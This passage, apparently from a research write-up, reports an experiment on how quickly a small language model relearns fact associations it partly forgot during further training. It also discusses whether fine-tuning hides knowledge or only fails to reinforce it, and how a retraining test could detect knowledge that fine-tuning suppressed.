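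After 100 steps of this training, the correct links had lost most of their advantage in the output, and the models began to relearn them. Zhou measured the odds of the right answer among the eight possible answers, so a general shift towards another format wouldn't affect the result. Models that had once known the link improved faster than those that had seen only its parts, but models that had learned a wrong answer did not. Earlier learning saved about 0.7 of a step, or 18% of the steps needed to teach a completely new fact.

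The saving was modest and measured in one small model, and the forgetting was only partial. When relearning began, the models that had learned the link still gave the right answer a somewhat higher probability, though the result held after Zhou adjusted for this. The saving also stayed about the same between steps 50 and 250, while these models' advantage in the output fell and then partly recovered. How far a fact had faded from the output was therefore a poor guide to how much easier it was to relearn.

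Quick relearning doesn't show whether fine-tuning suppressed an output or left it unboosted, because both kinds can return quickly if their features survive. A suitable control may also be hard to find, because almost every base model was trained on web pages and some toxic text. A researcher would have to pretrain a new model without them. Deeb and Roger's approach may be more practical for facts that a model stops giving after fine-tuning. A researcher could retrain the model on some of those facts and check whether unrelated ones also return.
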